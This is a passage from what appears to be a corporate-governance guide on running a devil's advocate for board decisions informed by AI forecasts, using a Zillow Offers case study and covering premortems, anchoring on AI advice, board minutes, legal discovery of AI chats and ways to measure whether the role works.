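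For the retailer, the leader might say, "It is December 2029, and we are closing most of the small-town shops. What happened?" One director may write that parking charges drove customers away, and another that the regional manager never visited. The devil's advocate can then test the plausible reasons with a break-even calculation.

Klein gives an example from a project to supply software to military planners. A team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version that they had been reluctant to mention, and the team switched to it. This resembles the hidden-profile problem, since the team member and the developers each held a fact that the group needed. The leader of a premortem also asks everyone for their own doubts, so the exercise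 may produce some of the sincere dissent that an assigned advocate can't supply.

The best-known number about premortems is wrong, or at least misleading. Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%, and cites a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants in the experiment gave about 30% more reasons, and that it didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. A longer list may help a devil's advocate, but it could also give her more weak reasons to discard.

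In a later, more direct test of the premortem in 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. According to Collins, a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. This rise makes sense if the solutions were good, but a board could also talk itself back into a bad plan this way.

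Collins also describes the experiment most relevant to boards. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Some teams used a premortem and others brainstormed. A panel of experts who didn't know which method each team had used judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. The premortem teams also identified more of the serious problems that people had missed in the real project behind the task.

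Two tests since 2020 had more mixed results. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students to evaluate a university's plan for responding to a security breach. A premortem lowered their confidence more than an unrelated task or imagining success did. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups did no better or worse than individuals on confidence or understanding. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, a devil's advocate who can't gather her colleagues may gain something from doing a premortem alone.

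*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which a total of 2,345 people made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems again reduced confidence, but people blamed their imagined failures more on bad luck and other things outside their control. They were no more likely to take action to improve their results.

If directors react in the same way, they will fill the retailer's list with outside causes such as recessions and wet summers, and nobody will write that the company chose poor sites. The leader could ask for at least two reasons within the company's control, though this is untested. The lack of extra action is a stronger reason to turn each serious item into a failure condition, with a limit and an early warning sign.

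Lower confidence doesn't prove that a decision is better, because a group can also lose confidence in a good plan. Peabody's 2017 master's thesis, *Improving Planning*, is one of the few studies to test what people did after a premortem. Teams of army cadets who had done one made fewer errors in field exercises. But the study had only 52 cadets, and planning an exercise under time pressure is very different from approving 40 shops.

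### Considering the opposite

People tend to examine evidence more harshly when they dislike its conclusion. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a remedy in two experiments. In one, people with firm views about the death penalty read research for and against its effect on murder rates. The researchers told some to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask at each step whether they would have made the same judgment of the study if its results had pointed the other way. The specific question reduced bias more than the general appeal to fairness did. The other experiment found a similar benefit when people tested their impressions of someone's personality.

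The devil's advocate can adapt this technique to a board paper. First she covers the result and writes down what she thinks of the paper's method. Then she imagines that the same method had produced the opposite result and asks whether she would still accept the method. Finally she lists specific reasons the actual figure could be too high or too low.

Suppose management supports the small-town forecasts with a survey of 200 shoppers. If the survey had found that shoppers didn't want the new shops, the finance director might have called 200 people far too few. He should apply the same standard to the favourable result. The devil's advocate needs to test her own evidence this way too, because she is looking for objections. She should ask whether she would still think ten shops were enough to learn from if the closed shops had turned out to be profitable.

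Listing reasons may also reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Every director who opens the board pack sees £0.50 million first, and may then think of £0.45 million as a cautious estimate. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting were less influenced by a suggested value when they listed arguments against it.

The evidence that considering the opposite improves individual judgments is reasonably good, and the anchoring result extends it to experts. These experiments didn't test boards or measure long-term business results. Still, a director could apply the method in ten minutes without management's cooperation.

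### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, started buying houses in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It made owners cash offers, set with the help of a pricing model, then renovated and resold the houses. The company planned to resell large numbers of houses quickly for a small profit on each, without betting on which way prices would move.

On an earnings call in November 2021, Zillow (2021) said it had to predict home prices accurately three to six months ahead and aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. The pandemic briefly froze the housing market, and then prices rose at a rate the company called unprecedented. Its margin was 5.76 points above break-even in the second quarter of 2021, but it expected the margin to be five to seven points below break-even in the fourth.

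Zillow was also buying homes much faster than it sold them. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the company bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. A shortage of renovation workers held up sales, and each delay left Zillow exposed to price changes for longer.

On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of the company's staff. It wrote down its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it predicted another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. The segment that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in 2021, according to Zillow's full-year results.

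Chief executive Rich Barton told investors that the company could have blamed extraordinary events, adjusted its models and carried on, but he thought it naive to assume that such events wouldn't happen again. The business needed to be much larger to make steady profits, and at that size a forecasting error could have put the whole company at risk.

The closing forecast was too pessimistic. Zillow's *4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022) reports that the remaining homes sold faster and on better terms than expected. The company still thought it had been right to leave because its forecasts were unpredictable, and an error in its favor is further evidence of that.

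Investors who sued Zillow gave a different explanation, which a judge summarised in the court rulings reproduced in Zillow's *Appendix* (2026). They claimed that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started Project Ketchup, in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. They also claimed that Zillow cut contractors' work and pay, so many turned down its jobs and unsold houses piled up. Zillow's lawyers denied fraud, and its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes the changes to offers as manual adjustments meant to make the algorithm more accurate.

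If a judge approves Zillow's settlement with investors, no trial will decide who was right. KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* reports that the Court declined to hear the company's appeal in October 2026. *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the company agreed later that month to pay $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and that it expected insurance to cover about $48 million.

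A second American case from 2026 involved similar claims. Retirement funds alleged that an online home-selling company had made false statements about its AI-powered pricing algorithm, and a federal judge in Arizona approved a $39 million settlement (Mealey's, *Investors, Online Home-Selling Company Reach $39M Settlement In Stock-Drop Suit*, 2026). The settlement doesn't establish whether the algorithm failed or why, so the case is much weaker evidence than Zillow's own account of its forecasting errors. But it suggests that Zillow wasn't the only company whose investors came to doubt what they had heard about a pricing model.

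### What a director could have asked in August 2021

The right questions are easy to find once the losses are public, so a fairer test is what a devil's advocate could have asked in August 2021, when Zillow had its second-quarter results and was still buying houses.

| Question | What the company could have known in August | What came out later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far can the margin move before we miss our target? | Two points either side of break-even | |
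| How far has it moved already? | 5.76 points above break-even in the second quarter | An expected five to seven points below in the fourth |
| How many houses will we buy before an error shows? | Three to six months' worth | 9,680 bought in the third quarter alone |
| Does anyone raise the model's price before we make an offer? | Whatever its purchasing managers were doing | Investors' claim of increases of up to 7% |

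The second question would have been the hardest to press, because the second quarter made money and few directors want to hear that a good result is a warning. But the margin was nearly three times as far from break-even as the target allowed. Some of the difference may have come from renovation or selling costs, so she would have had to ask how much came from prices. If most of it did, the company had shown that it couldn't forecast prices closely enough, and it had little reason to expect the next error to be in its favour too.

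The third question reveals the same problem as the retailer's 24 small-town shops. Errors on individual houses mostly cancel out, but a change in the housing market affects every house at once. At the third-quarter pace, Zillow would have bought roughly 9,700 to 19,400 more houses before it learned how the first ones had sold. A limit on the number of unsold houses would have reduced that exposure even without a better forecast.

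If the investors' claim about Project Ketchup is correct, the fourth question might have mattered most. Paying 7% more for a house that the model predicted would break even leads to a loss of about 7%, more than three times the company's lower limit. A devil's advocate who examined only the algorithm, not management's use of it, would have missed the problem.

Outsiders had some of this information too. In its petition, Zillow argued that press and analyst reports had already quantified its forecasting difficulties seven times without moving the share price, according to Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow's SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026). This claim about what investors knew helped Zillow's case. For a director, getting the information would have been easier than persuading the board to agree in August on how large an error would make it stop buying.

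## Running the session and recording it

The retailer's devil's advocate has her objections ready, including the failure condition for the 24 small-town shops. The board still has to hear them, get answers and vote. Research supports some of the steps below, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, so the timings are suggestions.

### The three weeks before the vote

The schedule uses the deadlines from the garden-centre mandate and adds two steps for the other directors:

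| Working days before the meeting | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 15 | The chair appoints the devil's advocate and tells the board why |
| 13 | Management hands over the model's documents |
| 7 | The other directors read one page of facts, without the forecast, and write down their own estimates |
| 5 | The board pack goes out with labels on the AI-generated parts, along with the devil's advocate's objections |
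| 3 | The other directors send any doubts to the company secretary |
| 2 | Management answers the objections in writing, and the secretary circulates the directors' doubts without names |
| 0 | The board discusses the proposal and votes |

*Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), a guide from Board Intelligence and the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland (CGI), recommends that companies always make clear where AI helped to produce board papers. The executive who presents a paper is still responsible for its content. A label can be short: "Our own model produced this forecast from the records of 600 open shops. The property director checked it and changed nothing."

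Labels are useful because directors read quickly, and a label on the forecast shows them where to slow down. According to Pantelides, the average pack reached 220 pages in 2025, and directors spend around four hours on it, or just over a minute a page.

Directors who do their own analysis with AI should label it too. DeNicola and colleagues advise boards to agree on a way to settle differences between a director's AI-generated analysis and management's figures, ideally before the meeting. If a director's approved AI tool puts small-town profit at £0.35 million a shop, the finance director should have a few days to find out why that differs from management's figure.

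Once management has answered her objections in writing, the devil's advocate can drop those it answered well and use her time in the meeting on the one or two weakest answers.

### Estimating before seeing the forecast

If directors start with the forecast of £0.50 million a shop, they may anchor on it. Researchers have tested whether people rely less on AI when they have to think first.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before accepting AI advice, such as having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. They found that these features reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations of the advice did, and helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that users gave the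 lowest ratings to the features that worked best.

Later studies suggest that a first estimate gives only partial protection. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own assessments before they saw an AI model's advice. On average they still moved about halfway towards the advice, and they seemed to move further under time pressure. A director who behaved the same way might first write down £0.30 million, see the forecast of £0.50 million and settle on £0.40 million. Because the board requires £0.36 million, her answer would change from no to yes.

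Moving halfway toward the forecast can be reasonable, since the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. But a director who wrote down her own estimate of £0.30 million can see that she has moved and ask what in the forecast justified it.

A confident first view could also make a director resist good advice as well as bad. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people had initially disagreed with an AI model. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of switching to the model's answer, after allowing for whether the person and the model were right. The analysis was exploratory, and everyone had answered first, so it doesn't show what effect answering first has.

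The order of the board papers may also matter. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people's estimates stayed closer to a suggested number when they saw it before the background information than when they saw it afterwards. The reported effect size doesn't match the averages, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

The evidence is good enough to justify ten minutes of each director's time. The page of facts could list the sites, rents and building costs, and the results of the existing small-town shops, including the ten that closed. Directors should estimate the profit per shop instead of answering yes or no, because a director who has committed herself to an answer may start defending it. For the same reason, they should keep their estimates private until the discussion. The devil's advocate has already seen the forecast, so she can skip this step.

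### Collecting doubts without names

In the company Hutcheson described, one director in three had written down unspoken doubts on contested items. Sending a doubt to the company secretary is easier than challenging the chief executive in person, particularly for a new director.

But if a director raises a doubt anonymously and management answers it poorly, the director can't reply without revealing who wrote it, and the discussion may move on. The other directors also can't tell how strongly the writer holds the view, which may matter if dissent works because it is sincere. On a board of nine, they may spend more effort guessing who wrote the doubt than considering it.

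In the experiment where software posted junior members' points as its own, senior members dismissed some of them as machine output. A company secretary can avoid part of this problem by introducing each item as a real director's doubt and keeping it separate from the devil's advocate's objections.

The retailer should therefore collect doubts anonymously but let their authors claim them. The chair might read out, "One of us thinks the small-town rents will rise," and ask who else is worried about that. The author can then speak as one of several people with the same concern, or stay silent.

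### Sixty minutes or thirty

| Part of the item | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chair states the decision and explains why the board is using a devil's advocate | 3 | 2 |
| Management corrects or updates its paper | 5 | 0, in writing |
| Each of the other directors names one doubt | 7 | 3, from the secretary's list |
| The devil's advocate presents her strongest objections | 5 | 3, one objection |
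| Management replies and she follows up | 15 | 7 |
| Open discussion, including the chair's questions | 15 | 10 |
| The board agrees any conditions and votes | 7 | 3 |
| The chair sums up the decision for the minutes | 3 | 2 |

Management doesn't present the proposal again because directors have had the paper for a week, and another presentation would take time and repeat the forecast. The FRC suggests inviting executives to explain the issues earlier, so that directors can raise concerns well before the decision. The retailer could do this at the previous board meeting.

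The devil's advocate can reasonably speak either before or after the open discussion. If she speaks first, the board hears her objections before it has settled on a view, when members are more willing to look at evidence on both sides. But they may then discuss only the objections she lists, or leave the objecting to her. If she speaks last, sincere dissenters can speak before her, but the board may have already made up its mind.

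As a compromise, the timetable gives each of the other directors a minute to name a doubt before the devil's advocate begins. The newest director should go first and the chair last, so that nobody has to contradict a more powerful colleague. The devil's advocate then speaks before the open discussion and can return to her objections during it. In the reoffending experiment, software that contributed throughout the discussion seemed slightly more useful than software that contributed only at the start, though the evidence was weak.

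If the session has only 30 minutes, the chair should cut the presentations and keep the follow-up questions, because directors can read a summary at home but need the meeting to see how the chief executive responds to a second question. Half an hour is still very little time for an £80 million decision. The FRC expects the chair to ensure that there is enough time for debate and that nobody cuts it short. If new facts are still emerging after 30 minutes, the chair should postpone the vote.

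### Finding out who shares the objection

Everyone on the retailer's board knows that the devil's advocate is arguing because the chair asked her to. Nemeth's work suggests that it wouldn't help much to tell them she believes her own argument. It may be more useful to find out whether anyone else agrees with her.

The chair can start by asking, "Who shares this concern, even slightly?" If another director says they do, the concern is sincere as well as assigned. If nobody speaks, the chair shouldn't press anyone to pretend to share it. The board can still check the facts behind the objection, because the closed shops' accounts will show the same figures whoever asks for them.

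The chair can then ask each director what would change their mind. One might say she would vote no if more than half of the closed shops had failed for lack of customers. If another says nothing would change his mind, the board learns that he has stopped weighing the evidence. The chair does best to ask before the answers to the outstanding questions arrive, since directors can easily move their thresholds afterwards.

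Management should also say which objection it finds strongest. Its executives know the plan best, and when they admit a weakness in their own proposal, directors will find it hard to dismiss as role-play. If the chief executive says all five objections are equally weak, the chair can ask which one he would investigate if he had to choose.

These questions are inferred from research on authentic dissent, and no experiment described here has tested them. Directors may answer politely without meaning it, especially if the chief executive reacts badly to the first honest answer. Corporate Board Member advises boards to acknowledge the devil's advocate's points during the meeting and follow up on serious ones.

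### Pressing a weak answer

The following exchange is invented. The devil's advocate has asked why the forecast ignores the ten closed shops. Management answered in writing that they "belonged to an earlier strategy".

"I accept that the strategy has changed," she says in the meeting. "How many of the ten closed because of the old strategy, and how many because too few people came in?"

The chief executive says the company has learned a lot since then and the model has an excellent record. "It does in large towns," she replies. "In small towns, its data only covers the shops that survived, so I'd still like the number." He admits he doesn't have it.

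The chair asks, "Would the accounts show it?" The chief executive thinks so and says the board could have them in about a week. "Suppose most of them closed for lack of customers," the chair says. "Would you still want to open all 24 next year?"

He takes a moment. "No," he says. "I'd want to open a few first."

When the chair asks whether anyone else is worried, a director who has barely spoken says she is. She lives near one of the sites, and two other chains have shut their shops there since the spring.

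The board approves the 16 large-town shops, at £32 million, and delays its decision on the other 24 until it has seen the accounts.

The devil's advocate makes progress by accepting the part of the answer that may be true and then repeating her question, without accusing anyone of hiding the closures. The chair gets a date for the missing information and a statement of what it would change. If the chief executive had said he would open all 24 shops whatever the accounts showed, the board would have learned that his case didn't depend on the accounts.

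### What the minutes should say

Minutes mainly record decisions and the reasons for them. For significant decisions, the FRC suggests that the minutes document the discussion, including the issues directors raised.

Australian guidance is more specific about how to record challenge. *Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025), a joint statement by the Australian Institute of Company Directors and the Governance Institute of Australia, a body for company secretaries, recommends recording directors' significant questions to management, along with the answers or promised action. It warns that minutes saying only that the board "noted" a key risk are unlikely to persuade a court.

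The same statement advises against minuting views that directors argue for but don't personally hold, which at first seems to rule out everything a devil's advocate says. A board can follow both pieces of advice by recording the issue and management's answer without attributing an opinion to her. For example:

> The board considered the proposal for 40 shops and the AI-generated sales forecast in paper 6. At the chair's request, one director argued against the proposal, regardless of her own view. The board questioned the small-town forecast because its data left out ten closed shops. Management agreed to provide the accounts of those shops within a week. The board approved the 16 large-town shops, for which the model had 570 comparable cases. It deferred its decision on the 24 small-town shops until it had reviewed the accounts.

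The second sentence of the minute records that the director was assigned the argument. Without it, a lawyer for unhappy shareholders might later quote the objection as proof that she believed the shops would fail. Recording the assignment doesn't excuse the board for ignoring a sound objection.

The minutes usually don't need to name the devil's advocate. *Minute taking* (2017), published by ICSA (now CGI), warns that naming individuals may weaken the board's collective responsibility. It also reports that naming them is becoming more common in financial services, where regulators assess directors individually. A bank may therefore decide to name the devil's advocate, in which case the minutes should state that the chair assigned the role.

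If the devil's advocate votes against the proposal or abstains, the minutes should record this as her own decision, separate from her assigned arguments. The Australian statement advises recording such votes, along with the majority's reasons for going ahead.

### AI notes and prompts as evidence

Many boards could now use software to transcribe meetings and draft the minutes. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026), which draws on guidance that CGI published in November 2026, warns that a company may have to disclose AI-generated transcripts and summaries in litigation. It recommends a written policy of treating them as temporary aids and deleting them once the board has approved the minutes. The company must stop deleting relevant material as soon as it expects a lawsuit. Davies' *Governance Insights 2026* goes further and advises companies to normally keep automatic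 recording and transcription turned off.

AI-drafted minutes could also leave out the challenge. The Australian statement points out that generative AI may rely mainly on the board papers, including management's recommendation, and fail to reflect directors' questions. Draft minutes of the retailer's meeting might describe the 40-shop plan in detail and omit the closed shops. The company secretary should take separate notes and check the draft against them.

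Prompts can become evidence too. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, were not legally privileged, so prosecutors could read them. His reasons were that Claude isn't a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data, and that the defendant had acted without his lawyer's direction. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if the lawyer had told the defendant to use Claude.

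The case concerned a criminal defendant and a publicly available tool, so courts may treat a company's private system differently. But a request for "the strongest case against these shops" is a business question, and a private system wouldn't turn it into legal advice. The devil's advocate should write her prompts assuming that a hostile lawyer may read them. It can help to say in the prompt that the chair assigned her to argue against the proposal.

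In a second case from 2026, such conversations became damaging evidence. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought an American studio for $500 million and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), a Delaware judge found that Krafton's chief executive feared he had agreed to a "pushover" contract and consulted an AI chatbot about taking control of the studio. Krafton then fired the studio's leaders for reasons the judge found to be pretexts. The chatbot sessions helped show this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO’s Bot Debacle* (2026). The chief executive admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the chats, as Information Age's *CEO's devious ChatGPT scheme falls apart in court* reports.

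A board's retention policy should treat AI conversations that produced a board paper differently from AI notes of the meeting. The company has good reason to keep the conversations with the paper, since they show what the board relied on. It can routinely delete the notes once the board has approved the minutes, unless it expects litigation. The company's lawyers should settle this policy before a dispute starts, when deletion is much easier to defend.

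### Protection and candour

A record of serious challenge can protect directors. The Australian statement notes that courts give minutes more weight than directors' memories, and may doubt that a board considered an issue if the minutes don't mention it. According to ICSA, American companies tend to keep minutes very brief because opponents in a lawsuit may obtain them. But ICSA argues that a little more detail about the reasons for a decision can show that the board acted in good faith, even if the decision turns out badly.

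However, people may speak less freely when they expect others to read what they said. One respondent to ICSA's consultation said that naming directors could stop them from asking an expert to explain a report in simple terms. Boards need that kind of question when an analyst presents a "typical error" of 35%. Mondaq's *Embracing artificial intelligence* adds that recording could instead make directors talk more, just to have a comment on record.

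These are practitioners' judgments, and none of the guidance measured how much recording changes what directors say. But they suggest keeping short minutes that give the issue, the answer and the reason for the decision, with few names and no transcript. Such minutes preserve most of the evidence a court would want, and a director can ask a basic question without having it recorded under her name.

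The devil's advocate should read the draft minutes before the board approves them. Under ICSA's guidance, directors can correct errors at the next meeting but can't add objections they didn't make at the time. If the draft says only that the board "discussed the forecast", she should ask the company secretary to mention the closed shops and the date by which management promised to provide their accounts.

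## Checking whether the role earns its time

The garden-centre board can't tell from the results of one purchase whether its devil's advocate helped. A single board also makes too few large decisions for anyone to judge the role by their results within a career.

### Why one board can't learn from its results

Suppose 30% of a board's major decisions turn out badly, and a devil's advocate would cut that to 20%. That would be well worth a few days' work. With ten major decisions a year, the board would expect three to turn out badly without the role and two with it, but either number could easily be one or two higher or lower by chance. If the board used the role in one year and not in the next, there is about a 40% chance that at least as many decisions would turn out badly in the year with the role as in the year without it.

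Researchers usually deal with luck by collecting enough cases to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if it exists. They also accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of decisions the board would need on each side is:

7.85 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 7.85 comes from the 80% and 5% standards. The first pair of brackets contains the variation in results expected from chance, and the second contains the improvement the board hopes to detect. Because the formula squares that improvement, detecting one half as large would take roughly four times as many decisions.

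The board therefore needs about 290 decisions with a devil's advocate and 290 without. At ten decisions a year, that would take 58 years in total. At six a year, as in the garden-centre rota, it would take 97. Even then, the comparison would be unfair if the chair had saved the role for the riskiest proposals, since more of those would have failed anyway.

### How often real boards disagree

Pooling results from many boards would supply the numbers much faster. Researchers have studied disagreement on hundreds of real boards, but the dissenters in the studies described here were directors voting as they saw fit, without being assigned to object.

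Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, read the full minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the state held about half or all of the shares. The boards wholly or partly refused the chief executive's proposal in 2.5% of all decisions and in 1% of decisions on business issues. Management almost never gave a board more than one option.

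Voting records leave out much of what happens in board meetings. In two of the companies, the board thought the chief executive's budget was far too high. One board demanded a new budget with large cuts. At the other, the chief executive said interfering with the budget was close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved it unchanged. A researcher with only the voting record would conclude that the second board had agreed with him. The boards also asked for more information on 8% of the issues they discussed, so a challenge was more likely to lead to a request for information than to a defeat.

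Open dissent is rarer still in China, where listed companies must disclose how independent directors vote. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, found dissent in about 0.6% of board meetings between 2004 and 2012. Almost a third of the disputed proposals concerned investments, acquisitions or restructuring, the kind of decision that might justify a devil's advocate. Boards passed 92% of the disputed proposals.

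Those votes still had consequences, because the public learned of them. The companies received more newspaper coverage, and their share prices fell by around 2% to 2.6% on average. A devil's advocate's objections stay inside the boardroom, so if they don't affect the proposal or what the directors do next, they have probably achieved nothing.

South Korean companies also disclose votes. *Board Diversity and Director Dissent in Corporate Boards* (Kim and Oh, 2017), a preliminary draft, examined 43,622 proposals at large listed companies. Boards rejected, deferred or modified about 1% of them. When at least one outside director dissented, only 27% of proposals passed unchanged, which looks far more encouraging than the Chinese figure.

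Newer Korean data suggest a less flattering explanation. The Asia Business Daily's *Survey of Board Agendas at 100 Listed Affiliates of Top Conglomerates* (June 2026) counted 2,929 agenda items. Boards rejected or deferred eight after opposition or withheld votes, and amended another nine after outside directors commented. In most of the eight, the company's insiders had already agreed with the outside directors. At LG Electronics, one outside director objected that buying control of a robotics company offered weak business benefits, but the other six directors approved the purchase.

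Low rates of dissent don't prove that boards approve bad proposals. One Korean director told the newspaper that companies often avoid submitting items likely to fail. If a chief executive drops a weak acquisition because she knows the board will attack it, the board has done its job, but no dissenting vote is recorded.

### Dissent and company performance

Some studies link disagreement with better results. Choi, Rabarison and Wang (2021) conclude that independent directors' dissent raises the value of Korean companies. Deakin University's *Better decision making through conflict* (2020) reports that companies whose directors are likely to agree make more extreme decisions and run a higher risk of bankruptcy. It inferred agreement from who had appointed the directors, without observing any arguments.

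Tipurić, Cindrić and Žuro (2025), in *Unpacking the Strategic Role of Supervisory Boards*, surveyed members of 44 Croatian boards. Boards whose members reported more differences of opinion were also more involved in strategy (correlation 0.61). But the same people rated both disagreement and involvement, and a board can be deeply involved in a strategy that fails.

Kim and Oh's results are more mixed and probably more useful to a chair. Rejecting proposals was associated with higher company value in complex businesses, where directors have more scattered information to combine, but with lower value in fast-changing industries, perhaps because the companies missed opportunities.

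These correlations can't settle whether dissent helps, partly because trouble at a company causes arguments. A simple comparison would therefore make dissent look harmful even if it helped. The University of Alabama's *Boardroom Brawls* describes research on American directors who left after a dispute. Their companies had been performing poorly for up to a year before the dispute, so the dispute can't have caused all of it. Jiang and colleagues likewise found more dissent at less profitable companies.

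The deterrent effect also distorts the comparison. Jiang and colleagues point out that managers are less likely to bring a doubtful proposal to directors they expect to oppose it. The most demanding board may then record no dissent and have excellent results, while a weaker board argues about one bad deal after another.

Dissent also tends to coincide with other changes. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* found that Chinese directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left, or in the 60 days before a chair's departure. If the company then does better, the new chair may be the reason.

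Better methods reduce these problems but don't remove them. Choi and colleagues matched otherwise similar companies. They also used instrumental variables, which rely on an outside influence that affects company value only by changing how much directors dissent. Matching fails if the companies differ in ways nobody recorded, and instrumental variables fail if the outside influence also affects value in some other way.

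A change in Korean law came closer to an experiment by barring listed companies, from 2020, from reappointing outside directors who had served more than six years. *Outside Director Tenure Limit* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2023) found that directors dissented more often afterwards, and that share prices had risen on the announcement at companies with long-serving directors. This is good evidence about the tenure limit but weaker evidence about dissent, because the new directors also brought different skills and had fewer old loyalties.

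Randomly assigning boards, or individual decisions, to have a devil's advocate or not would give a convincing answer. Fifty-eight boards making ten major decisions each could supply 580 decisions in a year, but the study would need more because decisions by the same board tend to be similar.

### What a board can measure

Until somebody runs such a trial, a board can check whether it is taking the steps that should lead to better decisions. The company secretary can keep half a page of notes on each decision, starting with a short debrief. Corporate Board Member suggests asking whether the discussion revealed anything the board had overlooked and whether people handled it respectfully.

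The most useful entry records what the challenge changed. The challenge might have altered the proposal, added a condition or led to a test, such as opening eight shops before the rest. The secretary should include changes that management made before the meeting, because a good written objection may have its effect then.

A change doesn't prove that the devil's advocate was responsible, since another director might have raised the same point. The board can check this with little extra work by having each director read management's paper and write down their main doubts before opening the devil's advocate's objections. If four directors had already written that the rival's price was too high, the role added little on that point, but it added a good deal if nobody else had noticed that all fourteen past takeovers were of out-of-town centres.

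The secretary should also count how many objections the devil's advocate wrote as failure conditions, and how many of those anyone later checked. Boards may well neglect the checking. A condition such as "the growth forecast fails if the rival's online orders fall 20% in six months" is useless if nobody looks at the orders in month six, so it needs a date for the check and a named manager to do it.

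### Scoring the directors' forecasts

Directors can also record probabilities. Before opening the objections, each writes down the chance of a specific event, such as the rival's sales rising at least 8% in the first year. They do it again just before the vote. Once the result is known, the Brier score measures how accurate each forecast was. It is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

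- A director said 90%, and it happened: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- A director said 90%, and it didn't happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so a board that averages more than that would have done better to shrug.

Comparing the two sets of forecasts matters most. If the challenge moves a director from 80% to 60%, her score improves from 0.64 to 0.36 if the event doesn't happen and worsens from 0.04 to 0.16 if it does. The change improves her score on average only if the true chance is below 70%. A devil's advocate who makes everyone less confident in sound proposals will therefore make the scores worse.

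This method gives an answer sooner than counting bad decisions, but it can still take years. If the true chance of such events were 60%, the board would need about 190 forecasts to detect the improvement with 80% power. At four forecasts on each of six decisions a year, that would take about eight years, and longer if forecasts about the same deal tend to go wrong together. The scores also reflect the whole discussion, including management's answers, so the board can't use them to isolate the devil's advocate's contribution.

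Some of the forecast events should be ones the board can observe even if it rejects the purchase. Otherwise, it will learn only about the proposals it approved. The secretary can record the average and range of the forecasts without names, because a lawyer might later use a named forecast against a director who wrote 40% and voted yes.

### Time, money and sound proposals

The rota allows 25 hours of directors' time for each decision, and management might spend another 30 hours on documents and answers. At an assumed £200 an hour, those 55 hours cost £11,000, and an outside analyst could add £10,000. If the purchase could lose the company £10 million, the role would pay for itself by cutting the chance of that loss by about 0.2 percentage points.

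The hours are therefore rarely a good reason to drop the role for a £60 million decision. Delaying or rejecting a sound proposal can cost far more than the hours do. If the forecast was right, postponing 16 small-town shops for a year would cost the retailer £2.24 million, more than a hundred times the cost of the challenge.

For this reason, a high rate of changed decisions does not by itself show that the role is working. Suppose an AI model makes ten recommendations, eight of them sound. One board changes only the two bad ones, while another changes those two and four sound ones. A simple count would make the second board's devil's advocate look three times as effective, although she persuaded the board to change half of the sound recommendations. In the news-sorting experiment, a devil's advocate similarly led people to reject more of the AI's correct advice.

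The secretary should keep rejected and delayed proposals on the list and return to them a year or two later. If another chain bought the rival and its sales grew by 11%, the objection was probably wrong, or at least the forecast was about right. Often there will be nothing to observe, in which case the secretary should enter "unknown" and the board shouldn't count the rejection as a loss avoided.

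### How the role goes wrong

The same records can show the role decaying, although most of the signs have an innocent explanation that the board should rule out first.

| What goes wrong | Sign in the records | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The objections become a ritual | They contain no figures or dates, and management answers each in a line | The proposal was sound |
| The questions are the same every time | March's objections would fit September's paper | Management never answered them properly |
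| The proposer chooses the devil's advocate | Swaps in the rota follow requests from the chief executive | The decision needed that director's expertise |
| The other directors fall silent | They write down fewer doubts, and nobody shares the assigned concern | The papers have improved |
| The board uses the challenge as a defence | The minutes mention "robust challenge" but give no answers | The secretary kept the minutes too short |

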